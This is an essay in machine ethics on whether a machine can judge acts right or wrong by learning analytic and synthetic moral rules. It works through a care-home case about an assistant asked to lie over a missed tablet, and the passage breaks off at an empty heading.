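# Programming machines for moral judgement with learned analytic and synthetic rules

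## The argument and the objection

Machine ethics is a field between philosophy and computer science that tries to make the behaviour of machines, and not only of the people who use them, ethically acceptable. One of its questions is whether a machine could judge an act to be right or wrong. One argument that it could is that a machine can learn analytic and synthetic rules and combine them with its knowledge of the facts to sort situations into right and wrong ones. Analytic rules define moral words, such as a rule about what counts as a lie. Synthetic rules add something about the world or about right and wrong, such as a rule that lying is wrong. The main objection is that sorting cases is not moral reasoning, because the machine doesn't deliberate or feel anything when it sorts them.

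In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor distinguishes four types of ethical agent, a typology that Czyszczoń (2025) was still testing against the European Union's AI Act. Ethical impact agents merely have moral effects, like a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. Implicit ethical agents have safety features built in, like a cash machine that checks the balance before it pays. Explicit ethical agents, the kind at issue here, apply general rules of conduct to many sorts of situation. Full ethical agents do this too, but they also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as adult humans do.

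### The five steps

No canonical text sets out the whole argument. This reconstruction draws on moral philosophy, the rule-based programs of machine ethics and recent work on language models.

1. To judge a case morally is to apply general rules to its facts.
2. Each of those rules is either analytic or synthetic.
3. A machine can learn rules of both kinds.
4. A machine can acquire the empirical knowledge that shows when a rule's conditions hold.
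5. So a machine can classify situations morally, for instance as permissible or wrong.

The argument uses premise 1 both to specify what to build and to justify counting the classification in step 5 as a moral judgement. If judging is only applying rules to facts, then a machine that applies the rules to the facts has made a judgement.

The closest published work is a conference paper, *Is Computer Ethics Computable?*, in which Lanzarone and Gobbo (2008) proposed combining abstract ethical rules with empirical knowledge that a program gathers from examples. They argued that rules alone cannot settle whether a vague word such as "injure" fits a situation, and that past cases without rules are fragments that do not carry over to new situations. They illustrated rules with exceptions in Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives what follows.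 The central rule of their example is that an agent behaves wrongly if the agent performs an action, the action causes a bad effect, and the program cannot prove the case to be an exception. The program judges it wrong to lie in answer to a valid accusation, but not to lie to save the life of a falsely accused friend. If the programmer then adds that saving a friend's life was also an acceptable motive for lying about the valid accusation, the program no longer judges that lie wrong.

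Lanzarone and Gobbo hand-coded both the acceptable motives and the fact that damage is bad, so the example shows how rules yield verdicts but not how a machine would learn such rules. They thought that ethics as a whole probably can't be captured by any finite set of axioms, but that part of it is computable, and that work on that part might make the remaining "residue" easier to see.

Premise 1 has a long history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, people in cultures with a Christian background standardly think of the moral person as someone who has learnt enough sound principles and has the skill to apply them, though that skill is far from mechanical. Many philosophers reject the premise outright. An older edition of the encyclopedia's *Moral Reasoning* calls it an implausible extreme to think that moral reasoning is simply the application of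 a correct theory by deduction and empirical inquiry. A defender cannot make premise 1 true by definition either. A prominent position holds that moral considerations are not codifiable, meaning that no finite set of rules can state them, and the current edition of *Moral Reasoning* points out that defining morality in terms of rules would beg the question against this position.

The evidence for premises 3 and 4 is partly empirical. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, called it an open empirical question whether robots can acquire ethical knowledge. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson describe an early positive result, in which a program extracted a principle about patients who refuse treatment from a few cases that ethicists had already judged. On premise 4, Moor thought in 2009 that computers' lack of common sense was probably the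 most serious objection to the whole project. Large language models have since greatly weakened that objection, at least for everyday facts that people write down. Fu, in a thesis at the University of Sheffield, goes further and argues from these models' performance that machines can already engage in moral cognition.

### Analytic and synthetic, a priori and a posteriori

Premise 2 needs two old distinctions that are easy to confuse. One concerns what makes a sentence true. An analytic sentence is true by virtue of the meanings of its words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) gives the example "Ophthalmologists are doctors". The truth of a synthetic sentence also depends on the world. "Ophthalmologists are rich" is synthetic, and a person could know what every word in it means and still have to check ophthalmologists' incomes to find out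 whether it is true.

The other distinction concerns how someone can be justified in believing a sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge*, a belief is justified a priori if its justification rests solely on understanding what the sentence claims, as with "All crows are birds". Justification is a posteriori, or empirical, if it also requires experience. "All crows are black" is an example, since being justified in believing it requires either testimony or having seen many crows, all of them black.

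The two distinctions do not match exactly. Kant held that all knowledge of analytic propositions is a priori but that some a priori knowledge is synthetic. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge, A Priori* gives his example, "7 + 5 = 12", in which he thought the idea of the sum does not contain the idea of twelve. *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* lists "It is wrong to punish the innocent" among its a priori examples, next to the empirical observation that people who suffer unjust punishment often become resentful. If the moral sentence is synthetic and a priori, a machine cannot learn it by counting instances, as it might learn the colour of crows. The sentence could still be false as a universal rule. The same entry gives the case of someone who punishes an innocent man to stop others from punishing him and many more innocent people.

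Some philosophers doubt that the analytic/synthetic line exists. Morton White and W. V. Quine argued in the early 1950s that the terms were too unclear to use, and Bealer (1998), in *Analyticity*, reports that scepticism still prevails even though several prominent philosophers reject these arguments. The argument for programming machines this way does not depend heavily on a sharp line. Premise 2 is close to a truism if the line is sharp, and if it is blurred, a machine can still learn the rules without sorting them. The distinction serves as a rough guide to where each rule might come from.

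For that purpose, synthetic rules need to be divided further into empirical generalisations, which are about how the world works, and substantive moral principles, which are about which features of an act make it right or wrong.

### A case: the missed tablet

A care home gives its residents a talking assistant that keeps track of their medicines. One evening a resident leaves her anti-seizure tablet in its cup and tells the assistant to say she took it if her daughter rings. The daughter rings and asks whether her mother took the tablet.

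The case is invented, but the setting is realistic. Anderson and Anderson used their learned principle in EthEl, an eldercare system that determines when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to contact a supervisor. The principle balances respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and promoting the patient's welfare. The daughter's question adds a duty of truthfulness, which is not among these.

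The assistant has these facts:

- The mother did not take the tablet, and the assistant's log shows this.
- She has asked the assistant to say that she did.
- She understands what the tablet is for.
- The daughter wants to know, and she will believe what the assistant tells her.

It does not know why the mother skipped the dose, or whether the daughter has any formal say in her care. At least these rules bear on the case:

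| Rule | Kind |
|---|---|
| A lie is a statement the speaker believes false, made in order to be believed. | Analytic |
| Missing this drug raises the risk of a seizure. | Synthetic, empirical generalisation |
| Relatives who think a resident took her dose do not alert the nurse. | Synthetic, empirical generalisation |
| There is a duty not to lie. | Synthetic, substantive moral principle |
| There is a duty to protect people from serious harm. | Synthetic, substantive moral principle |
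| There is a duty to respect a competent adult's wishes about her treatment and about who hears of it. | Synthetic, substantive moral principle |

The three duties are what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties. Each counts for or against an act, but other duties can outweigh it.

The assistant can answer yes, answer no, or decline and suggest that the daughter ask her mother. A verdict labels each of these permissible or wrong, and more than one set of labels is defensible. Perhaps answering yes is wrong and answering no is permissible. Perhaps disclosing the truth against the mother's wishes is also wrong, so only declining is permissible, though the daughter may infer the truth from a refusal. Someone who gives great weight to the mother's authority over her own life might call the lie permissible. The assistant can establish from the log and the definition of a lie alone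 that answering yes would be a lie, but to establish that it would be wrong, it also needs a moral principle and a way to resolve that principle's conflict with the others.

### Where the objection strikes

Critics hold, for two separate reasons, that even if the assistant correctly labels the answer "yes" as wrong, it has not made a moral judgement.

The first is that it has not deliberated. To deliberate is to work out what to do by finding, weighing and revising reasons, with the option of changing the question or the principles. A good care worker might put the daughter's question aside briefly and ask the mother why she left the tablet. *Thinking the particular as contained under the universal* sets out Kant's distinction between determining judgement, in which the judge already has the rule and brings the case under it, and reflecting judgement, in which the judge has only the case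 and must find the rule. Premise 1 describes only determining judgement. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) draws a related distinction between applying a moral rule and justifying it. An assistant can apply its duty not to lie flawlessly without examining whether it ought to have that duty, or have it in that form.

So the complaint about deliberation attacks premise 1. It can also be used against premise 3, because if a good judge's knowledge cannot be codified, there is no complete set of rules for a machine to learn. Moor replies that even if ethics has no algorithm, people still manage to act ethically by some procedure, and a robot could have an equivalent one. This is a fair defence of the conclusion that machines can judge. But it gives up premise 1 by no longer relying on rules, so a defender of the five steps cannot simply adopt it.

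The other complaint is that the assistant is not sentient, meaning that it cannot feel anything, such as pain or pleasure. The philosopher Carissa Véliz denies on this ground that algorithms can be moral agents. If feeling is part of what a moral judgement is, the assistant only classifies, even if premises 2 to 4 are all true. The complaint is then again an objection to premise 1, which links classifying to judging. If feeling is instead a source of knowledge, the complaint is an objection to premise 4, since a machine that has never been frightened or in pain may miss facts that matter. Moor concedes that robots without empathy would sometimes overlook human needs. He suggests a database of those needs and their outward signs, so that a robot could infer what it cannot feel.

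Appealing to Kant does not help either side much. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Theory of Judgment*, his theory makes applying rules essential to judgement, which favours the argument's defenders, but it also makes every judgement a conscious cognition.

### Three things "moral judgement" can mean

Much of the dispute depends on which kind of moral judgement the parties have in mind. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, Jacob Sparks distinguishes several uses of the phrase, three of which matter here.

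In the loosest sense, a moral judgement is any output with moral consequences. Machines that assign risk scores, diagnose disease or drive cars make moral judgements in this sense, and asking whether they can do so only means asking whether people can trust them with the task. Even an assistant with no moral rules would make a moral judgement when it reads the log and reports that the tablet is still in the cup.

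"Moral judgement" can also mean a correct moral verdict, or behaviour that fits some ethical theory. This is the sense used in work on whether machines have what Graff describes as the capacity to reach morally right decisions. Correctness alone is an easy standard to meet. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* describes a hypothetical machine whose code contains only intrinsically good actions, which it repeats in a loop. By this standard the machine is morally perfect, even though it never looks at a case. Correctness is also hard to check. In *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, Frank and Klincewicz (2016) compare a machine that detects moral facts to a microscope, and observe that people could test its answers only against their other values, principles and cases.

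Sparks himself uses "moral judgement" to mean a judgement about what is right or good, where "right" is not shorthand for something else. In his view, a machine that treats every moral question as a question about utility, or about which prima facie duty is heaviest, does not make such judgements, even if it always behaves well. An agent that makes them must be able to wonder whether maximising utility, or satisfying the heaviest duty, is right. Sparks connects this ability with a capacity to step back from one's own motivations.

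Philosophers also disagree about whether moral judgement requires motivation. Frank and Klincewicz describe psychopaths who can tell right from wrong as well as anyone but have no inclination to act on it. Internalists, who think a moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation with it, say that these people do not make genuine moral judgements, while externalists say that they do. If the externalists are right, an assistant that labels the lie wrong has made a moral judgement even if the label does not motivate it, provided that the label has moral content. If the internalists are right, its builders still have to supply something that would count as motivation in a machine. Frank and Klincewicz note that externalism is easier to implement, but that this does not make up for getting morality wrong.

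The argument's defenders want a conclusion about judgements that something is right, wrong, good or bad, and such a judgement is more than an output with consequences. With good rules and accurate facts, step 5 would produce correct verdicts, but whether those verdicts have moral content depends a good deal on the analytic rules. If some rule states what "wrong" means, a machine that has learnt and uses it has at least a claim to be thinking about wrongness. Sparks denies that any of the traditional theories captures the meaning of "good" or "right". The definition of a lie is much less contentious, but a machine could know it without knowing what "wrong" means.

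## Which moral rules are analytic and which are synthetic

The care home's assistant can infer from its log, definitions and empirical generalisations that answering yes would be a lie and would make it less likely that anyone will deal with the missed dose. But it can't infer that answering yes would be wrong, however many facts about seizures, nurses and daughters it adds, because none of its premises contains the word "wrong".

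The substantive moral principles bring the machine closer to an answer. If there is a duty not to lie, then at least one duty counts against answering yes. Applying the duty to protect people from serious harm also requires the premise that a seizure is a serious harm, which isn't purely a medical claim because it depends on what is bad for a person. Any rule that resolves conflicts between the duties is also a substantive moral principle.

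### Hume's gap

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how the second follow from the first. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018) use the philosopher Daniel Singer's modern version, according to which no valid argument has only non-normative premises and a "relevantly normative" conclusion.

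The word "relevantly" excludes valid arguments whose premises give no support to the moral part of the conclusion. For example, "the mother did not take the tablet" implies "either the mother did not take the tablet or it is wrong to tell her daughter", because logic lets anyone add any alternative to a true sentence. Kim and colleagues deal with such cases by asking what grounds a conclusion. If premises fully ground a normative conclusion, at least one of them is normative.

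The one way to avoid the gap is to define "wrong" in non-moral terms. If "wrong" meant "causes more suffering than the alternatives", the assistant could reach a verdict from facts and definitions alone. Its definition of a lie is not enough for this because it contains no moral word. So whether a machine needs substantive moral principles as a separate input depends on whether some true definition connects "wrong" to features the machine could identify without already making moral judgements.

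### "Murder is wrong"

Many ordinary moral rules seem to be analytic. If "murder" means wrongful killing, "murder is wrong" is as analytic as "bachelors are unmarried", but it means only that wrongful killings are wrong. A machine that has learnt this rule cannot use it to classify a killing until something else settles which killings are wrongful. To decide whether a soldier who kills, or a doctor who switches off a ventilator, has committed murder, the machine would first have to decide whether the killing was wrong, which is what the rule was supposed to determine.

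The builders could instead give the machine a definition that contains no moral words, such as a lawyer's definition of murder as unlawful killing with intent to kill or to cause serious injury. The machine could apply this using facts about the law and the killer's intentions. But "murder is wrong" would then be synthetic, meaning that it has content but isn't true by meaning alone, and it would be open to counterexamples. Some legal systems have allowed owners to kill slaves, and those killings would not be murder under this definition, although they were plainly wrong.

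Philosophers call words that both describe and evaluate "thick", and contrast them with "thin" words such as "wrong" and "good". "Cruel" is a better example than "murder", because its descriptive part is richer. Someone who calls an act cruel implies that it involves suffering, and that the person who caused the suffering was indifferent to it or enjoyed it. A machine could learn from the way people talk that tormenting an animal for fun is cruel and that filling a tooth isn't. Inferring that an act is wrong because it is cruel is less secure. People sometimes describe an act as cruel but necessary, so the meaning of "cruel" implies at most that cruelty counts against an act. Some thick words don't imply even that much, since a person can understand what "blasphemous" means and see nothing wrong with blasphemy.

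A premise that looks factual can also contain a moral judgement if it uses a thick word. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) argue that moral reasoning is fundamentally rule-based. Their example combines the rule that it is wrong to lie gratuitously to someone with the "empirical premise" that Jane gratuitously lies to Mary. But "gratuitously" means something like "without good reason". The assistant can establish from its log that it would be lying to the daughter, but to establish that the lie would be gratuitous, it would first have to decide whether the mother's wish for privacy is a good reason.

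People who oppose euthanasia often call it murder, while people who defend it don't, though both may know the same medical facts. A machine that learns the word "murder" from their conversations will also pick up some mixture of their moral views.

### Moore's open question

The best-known argument against defining moral words in non-moral terms is G. E. Moore's open question argument, from *Principia Ethica* (1903). It goes as follows, with pleasure as the example.

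1. If "good" meant "pleasant", then asking "This is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as asking "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?"
2. It isn't pointless. Someone who understands both words can sensibly wonder about the answer.
3. So "good" doesn't mean "pleasant".

Moore thought the same would happen with any other natural property substituted for pleasure, and concluded that goodness is a simple, non-natural property. The argument also applies to "wrong". Even if the assistant knows that answering yes would deceive the daughter and leave the mother at greater risk, it still makes sense to ask whether doing so would be wrong.

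Moore's argument has two standard replies. The first is that a correct definition may not be obvious, so a competent speaker might sensibly question it. The second is that the argument is about meanings, while Moore's conclusion is about properties. For most of history people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though water and H₂O are the same thing. The argument therefore doesn't show that goodness isn't a natural property.

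Evers and Streumer (2016) report in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?* that almost all philosophers think the concept of wrongness is not equivalent to any natural concept. They name Frank Jackson and Stephen Finlay as exceptions. If the majority is right, people who build moral machines won't find a short definition that lets a machine derive moral verdicts from facts alone, and they will have to get the substantive principles from something other than definitions.

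### Principles that are synthetic but not empirical

Kant held that moral rules come from reason. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he called the categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality, a synthetic a priori practical proposition. In its best-known form, it requires people to act only on principles they could will as universal laws.

Kant classified the categorical imperative as synthetic a priori by comparing it with rules about means and ends. He thought that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it, and that this is analytic because willing the end already includes willing the means. A nurse who is determined to prevent seizures is therefore committed to giving out the tablets needed to prevent them. The categorical imperative is synthetic because it applies to people whatever their ends are, so nobody can derive it by analysing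 what someone already wills. It is a priori because it is supposed to hold necessarily, and experience shows only what people do and want.

Paul Boghossian defends a similar classification without relying on Kant's system. In *Normative Principles Are Synthetic A Priori* (2021), he distinguishes two ways meaning might justify a moral principle. Accepting the principle might be part of what it takes to have the moral concept, or a person who has the concept might be able to see that the principle is true just by thinking about what it means. Boghossian thinks a modified version of Moore's argument rules out the first possibility, along with reductive definitions of moral words, but that ruling out the second needs a separate argument.

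The running case makes his conclusion plausible. One care worker thinks it would be wrong for the assistant to lie to protect the mother's privacy, and another thinks it would be permissible. Neither seems to misunderstand the word "wrong", and thinking more about its meaning seems unlikely to settle their disagreement. But if neither experience nor understanding is enough to justify belief in a moral principle, the difficulty for the view is to explain what is. The usual candidate is intuition, and people's intuitions conflict.

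In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim try to do without intuition. They start from the idea that an action differs from a mere bodily movement because a person does it for reasons. Reasons are general, so someone who thinks certain reasons justify an act must accept that they would justify it for anyone. Suppose a man lies because it is convenient to deceive someone. If everyone lied whenever it was convenient, nobody would believe the lies, and his reason for lying would disappear. He can't rationally believe that his reasons would still hold if everyone acted on them, so Hooker and Kim conclude that the lie is unethical.

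This derivation uses the empirical claim that people would stop believing convenient lies, but no opinion polls or ethicists' verdicts. Kim and colleagues later turned such claims into "test propositions" that a machine could check by observation. The derivation also assumes that acting on inconsistent reasons of this kind is unethical and not merely irrational. Someone could understand all the words in that premise and still doubt it, so the principle looks synthetic, as Kant thought.

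### Moral words and common moral belief

Frank Jackson disagrees with this approach. He thinks meanings and facts together determine which acts are right, but the definitions of moral words are much longer than the ones Moore considered. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit model their account on a theory about words for mental states. On that theory, "pain" means whatever state plays a certain role in people's everyday understanding of the mind, such as being caused by injuries and making people wince. Likewise, on their account, an act is morally right if it has the property that plays the "morally right" role in folk morality, the network of moral beliefs that ordinary people share.

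The construction has three steps. First, write out folk morality as one very long sentence M(right, wrong, good, …). It would include general beliefs, such as that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, and more specific ones, such as that there is usually something wrong with breaking a promise. Second, replace each moral word by a variable, which gives M(x₁, x₂, x₃, …). Third, define the moral words by the properties that make the result true:

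*An act is right if and only if it has the property x₁, where x₁, x₂, x₃, … is the one sequence of properties for which M(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) is true.*

The definition has no moral word on its right-hand side, so in principle it closes Hume's gap. It can also explain why Moore's question feels open, since the definition is too long for anyone to take in at a glance. *van Roojen Reviews Jackson and Pettit* (1995) says the analysis was meant to give moral beliefs ordinary factual content while still explaining why their connection with motivation is not accidental.

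The phrase "the one sequence" is the weak point. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects that if folk morality is undemanding enough to guarantee that some properties satisfy it, several sets of properties may satisfy it equally well. Jackson also argues that, because moral differences require descriptive differences, every ethical property must apply to exactly the same things as some descriptive property. Williamson replies that this conclusion follows only from stronger and more doubtful versions of the premise.

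The problem of uniqueness matters in the care home. Everything people agree on about honesty and privacy may be compatible with two ways of weighing them, one that makes it wrong to keep the mother's secret and one that permits it. In that case, the definition doesn't settle what the assistant should do. Jackson replies that the relevant theory is "mature" folk morality, which is what present folk morality would become after a great deal of criticism and debate. This may well remove some of the ambiguity, but it also means nobody can write the definition down until the debate is over, and the debate consists of moral reasoning.

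### Conceptual truths with moral content

*The moral fixed points* (Cuneo and Shafer-Landau, 2014) also connects moral principles with meaning, arguing that some substantive moral principles are conceptual truths, but it does not reduce moral concepts to natural ones. Its examples include that it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure or to break a promise on which someone is relying simply for convenience, and that there is some moral reason to help people in distress when helping is very easy and requires very little sacrifice. "Wrong" here means that something counts against the act, though the act may not be wrong all things considered. The principles apply only to beings like us in worlds like ours.

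On their account, it is a conceptual truth that such humiliation is wrong if the concept of wrongness, by its essence, applies to anything that counts as such humiliation. They offer four signs of a conceptual truth: it is necessarily true if true at all, it helps fix what the subject matter is, denying it would bewilder people who have the concepts, and people can know it simply by understanding it. They distinguish conceptual truths from analytic ones, which they take to be sentences that are true by the meanings of their terms, and they don't think conceptual truths have to be obvious or trivial. One of their non-moral examples, that a justified true belief isn't always knowledge, took philosophers a long time to notice.

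Cuneo and Shafer-Landau see their view as extending Philippa Foot's point about thick words. Foot argued that the meaning of "rude" limits what could count as rude behaviour, and they think "wrong" has such limits too. On their view, a person who rejects many of the fixed points isn't really thinking about morality. It follows that a moral error theorist, who believes that nothing is wrong, has a conceptual deficiency.

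Evers and Streumer think that this goes too far. They imagine a Christian who holds that God rewards benevolence, and that any faith without this belief is not Christianity. Even if the Christian is right, it isn't a conceptual truth that God rewards benevolence, because it isn't a conceptual truth that God exists. At most it is a conceptual truth that if God rewards anything, God rewards benevolence. Similarly, the concept of wrongness might guarantee that *if anything is wrong*, slaughtering people for recreation is wrong, and an error theorist can accept that. "Unmarried men are bachelors" needs no such condition, because being an unmarried man is enough to make someone a bachelor.

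Cuneo and Shafer-Landau could answer that wrongness doesn't require anything more of the world either. Evers and Streumer reply by imagining an "anti-moralist", who has a rival concept that guides his actions and his blame just as "wrong" guides ours. Under his concept, it is a conceptual truth that stopping recreational slaughter is forbidden. If having the concept and finding acts that fit it were enough to make such claims true, his claims would be as true as ours. This seems to me a serious problem for anyone who wants moral truths to be objective.

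It matters less to someone building a machine, who can add the premise that some things are wrong and then derive the fixed points from the conditional versions.

The more practical limitation is that the fixed points decide few cases. Most of the examples rule out competing reasons in advance, with phrases such as "simply for pleasure" or "just because they have inconvenienced you". The mother in the care home has a reason for her request that the assistant doesn't know, and the assistant has to weigh her wishes against honesty and her safety. Even if it had learned every principle on the list, it might still not know whether it may agree to her request.

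### Goodness as something to discover

Synthetic naturalists agree with Moore that "good" can't be defined in natural terms, but they hold that goodness is still a natural property. They think people have to find out which one by investigation, as chemists found out what water is. Defenders of this view include Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon, who argue that moral properties appear in good explanations of what happens. For example, the injustice of an institution may help to explain why people revolt against it.

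A machine can learn the most from observation under this view. Frank and Klincewicz point out that if moral properties have effects, a machine might detect effects that people are not sensitive enough to notice. It might also avoid some human distortions, such as the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised the best-known objection in the early 1990s, with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They imagine a planet whose inhabitants use the word "right" to guide and criticise conduct, as people on Earth do, but a different property regulates their use of it. On Earth the property might have to do with consequences, and on the other planet with duties. If "right" stood for whichever property regulated its use, visitors from Earth would not be disagreeing with the inhabitants about what is right, any more than two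 people disagree when one is talking about river banks and the other about savings banks. Yet they do seem to disagree. A naturalist has to explain this apparent disagreement, and a machine investigating rightness needs a way to determine which property it is investigating.

### If Quine is right

All these positions depend to some extent on a difference between truths of meaning and other truths. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine argued that nobody had explained this difference without circular reasoning. "No bachelor is married" is supposed to be analytic because "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms. One test for whether two terms are synonyms is whether swapping them ever makes a true sentence false. But in a simple language, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" could pass that test despite differing in meaning, because they apply to the same animals.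 The test can tell them apart only if the language has a word like "necessarily", and Quine thought that people could understand the relevant sense of "necessarily" only if they already understood "analytic".

Quine also argued that experience tests beliefs in groups rather than one at a time. Someone can keep any sentence by changing enough others, and no sentence is immune from revision. H. P. Grice and P. F. Strawson replied in 1956 that people who have learnt the analytic-synthetic distinction largely agree about how to apply it to new sentences, which would be surprising if there were no distinction to learn.

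The definition of a lie shows why Quine's position is attractive. The assistant's definition requires a liar to intend to be believed. But a witness may deny in court what everyone present knows to be true, without expecting to convince anyone, and many philosophers think this witness is lying. If these philosophers persuade the builders to drop the requirement, it isn't clear whether the builders have changed the meaning of "lie" or corrected a mistake about lying.

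Most of the argument for programming a machine in this way still holds if Quine is right. The machine can still have some rules that it gives up only as a last resort and others that it revises easily, and it can use both to reach a verdict. Hume's gap also remains, since an inference from purely factual premises to a moral conclusion still needs a premise that connects the two. But the builders can no longer treat any such connection as beyond criticism because it is a definition. Morton White, who attacked the analytic-synthetic distinction at the same time as Quine, later extended to ethics the idea that beliefs are tested together, so that a person who can't accept a moral conclusion may give up either the moral principle or one of the factual premises that led to it.

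### What different data could teach a machine

The positions differ on what data a machine would need to learn from. The table shows what each kind of data could contribute if each position were true.

| View of substantive principles | How people use moral words | Observation of the world | People's moral verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic a priori | What the principles mean, but not whether they are true | Whether a principle applies to a case | At most, evidence of truths that reason can establish without them |
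| Moral functionalism | Part of the role that defines each moral word | Which acts have the property that fills the role | Raw material for the definition, subject to criticism |
| Conceptual moral truths | The concepts, and through them the fixed points | Whether a case falls under a fixed point | Evidence of which concepts people have |
| Synthetic naturalism | Which property the words stand for | What that property is and what has it | Clues about where to look |

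Observation of the world could reveal the basic principles only on the last view, and even then the machine needs language to know what to look for. If the principles are synthetic and a priori, a machine might in theory need no moral data. *Against Coercion* (2026) takes up this possibility and compares moral truths to a mathematical proof, where a human, an AI and an extraterrestrial would all reach the same result. It infers that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. Realism alone doesn't support this inference, because synthetic naturalists are also realists, and they would expect a machine without the right observations to get morality wrong. Even if reason is enough to discover moral truths, recognising a moral truth leads to adopting it only if moral judgement brings motivation with it,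 which externalists deny.

Antirealists deny that there are mind-independent moral facts. Frank and Klincewicz argue that an antirealist can therefore only expect a machine to do what people do when they form moral judgements, and they compare such a machine to a weather model, which predicts likely outputs from given inputs. People's verdicts would be the right data for this machine, since its purpose is to reproduce them. Realists can build such a model too, but for them it is a model of human psychology that may or may not track what is right.

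A machine that learns from text receives different kinds of data mixed together. For example, the sentence "It was wrong of the nurse to lie to the patient" shows how to use the word "wrong", reports that a nurse lied and judges the lie.

### Deriving "ought" from opinion

Hooker and Kim object to using verdicts as training data, as Anderson and Anderson did when their program extracted its principle from cases that ethicists had judged. Anderson and Anderson follow Ross, who thought that ethics should start from what reflective, educated people believe about right and wrong, much as a natural science starts from observations. Hooker and Kim reply that intuitions respond to morally irrelevant features of a situation, and that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. They add that such a program doesn't help where the experts disagree, and that a machine can't always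 avoid the choice, because doing nothing is also a choice.

Their evidence about ethicists is indirect. They acknowledge in a footnote that the review they cite is about whether ethicists' behaviour matches their ethical beliefs, not about ethicists' intuitions. Kim and colleagues later cited more direct evidence from studies in which professional philosophers' judgements about cases were as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant factors as lay people's.

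One of Hooker and Kim's examples is close to the missed tablet. A patient refuses medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable, and the system must decide whether to notify a supervisor. Anderson and Anderson say it should not, because notifying would violate the patient's autonomy. Hooker and Kim say that the book this answer relies on supports it only with its authors' expert opinion. On Hooker and Kim's own account, an act violates someone's autonomy only if it interferes with what she plans to do. The patient may prefer that the supervisor doesn't find out, but because that preference isn't a plan, going against it wouldn't violate her autonomy.

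By the same reasoning, the assistant wouldn't violate the mother's autonomy by telling her daughter about the tablet, unless the daughter would then stop her mother from doing something she had planned. Many people would see this as a reason to doubt the definition of autonomy, not their own view about medical privacy. They would be using an intuition as evidence against a principle, and it is hard to see how else anyone could test such a definition.

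A more general objection is that learning ethics from opinion derives an "ought" from an "is". Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, give the example of someone who argues that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. They illustrate the practical danger with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learnt from conversations on Twitter and began to answer racist and misogynistic messages with similar ones. They accept that adding a premise such as "machines ought to reflect observed human values" would make the argument valid, but they reject that premise because people regularly behave badly and whole societies have condoned slavery.

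The Moral Machine, a website about dilemmas for self-driving cars, has gathered over 30 million responses from more than 180 countries. Kim and colleagues see no fallacy in using these to summarise what people in different cultures prefer, but they do see a problem in treating the summary as a guide to what cars should do. In their 2018 paper, they reconstruct one such proposal, which combines individual responses by a points system like those used in elections. The argument needs the premise that the option with the most points is the right thing to do. This premise makes the argument valid, but it is doubtful. They point out that in the 1830s a Pennsylvania constitutional convention voted by 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

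A defender of learning from verdicts can make the more modest claim that opinions are evidence of moral truths but don't make them true. Similarly, a doctor's diagnosis is a good reason to think that a patient has a disease, though it doesn't cause the disease. On this view, the step from "ethicists think lying to the daughter is wrong" to "lying to the daughter is wrong" is not a deduction. It relies on the further premise that ethicists are usually right about such cases, and its conclusion is only probable.

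Kim and colleagues give two replies to this reading of Anderson and Anderson. The first is that nobody can check whether the experts are usually right without already having identified the valid principles in some other way. The second is that anyone who could identify the principles that way might as well give them to the machine and leave the experts out.

The second reply is weak. A person may recognise the right answer in clear cases without being able to state the principle behind them, which is why a learning program could be useful. The first reply is harder to answer. People can't check their eyesight without relying on their senses either, but they can use it to make predictions that succeed or fail, and ethics offers few tests like that. Builders can instead look for judges whose verdicts stay the same when irrelevant details change, who have no stake in the outcome, and who still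 agree with one another after hearing the arguments on both sides. Kim and colleagues concede that learning from experience doesn't automatically involve the fallacy, particularly if ethical principles validate what the machine has learnt.

The is-ought objection succeeds against a machine that treats common behaviour or majority opinion as right by definition, but not against one that treats judges' careful verdicts as fallible evidence of what is right. The builders of the second machine still need to give a reason to trust their judges on the kinds of case it will handle. Agreement among the judges is a fairly weak reason if they all learnt their ethics from the same books.

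## How facts are connected to rules

Suppose the builders of the care home's assistant have chosen a set of principles and have good reason to trust them. The assistant still has to get from a log entry and a telephone call to a verdict on answering yes. The oldest account of such a step is Aristotle's practical syllogism, which combines a general principle with a particular fact. In one of his examples, a person thinks that one should taste everything sweet, sees that this thing is sweet, and tastes it unless something prevents him. For Aristotle the conclusion is an action. Machine ethics usually puts a label in its place:

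1. There is a duty not to lie. (principle)
2. Answering yes would be lying. (fact)
3. So a duty counts against answering yes. (conclusion)

The principle bridges Hume's gap between facts and moral conclusions, and the inference is valid because both premises contain the idea of lying. But the word "lie" doesn't occur in the assistant's records. The log shows that a tablet stayed in its cup, and the daughter has asked a question. Most of the difficulty is in redescribing these events as an opportunity to lie, which someone or something has to do before the principle can apply.

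### What counts as a lie

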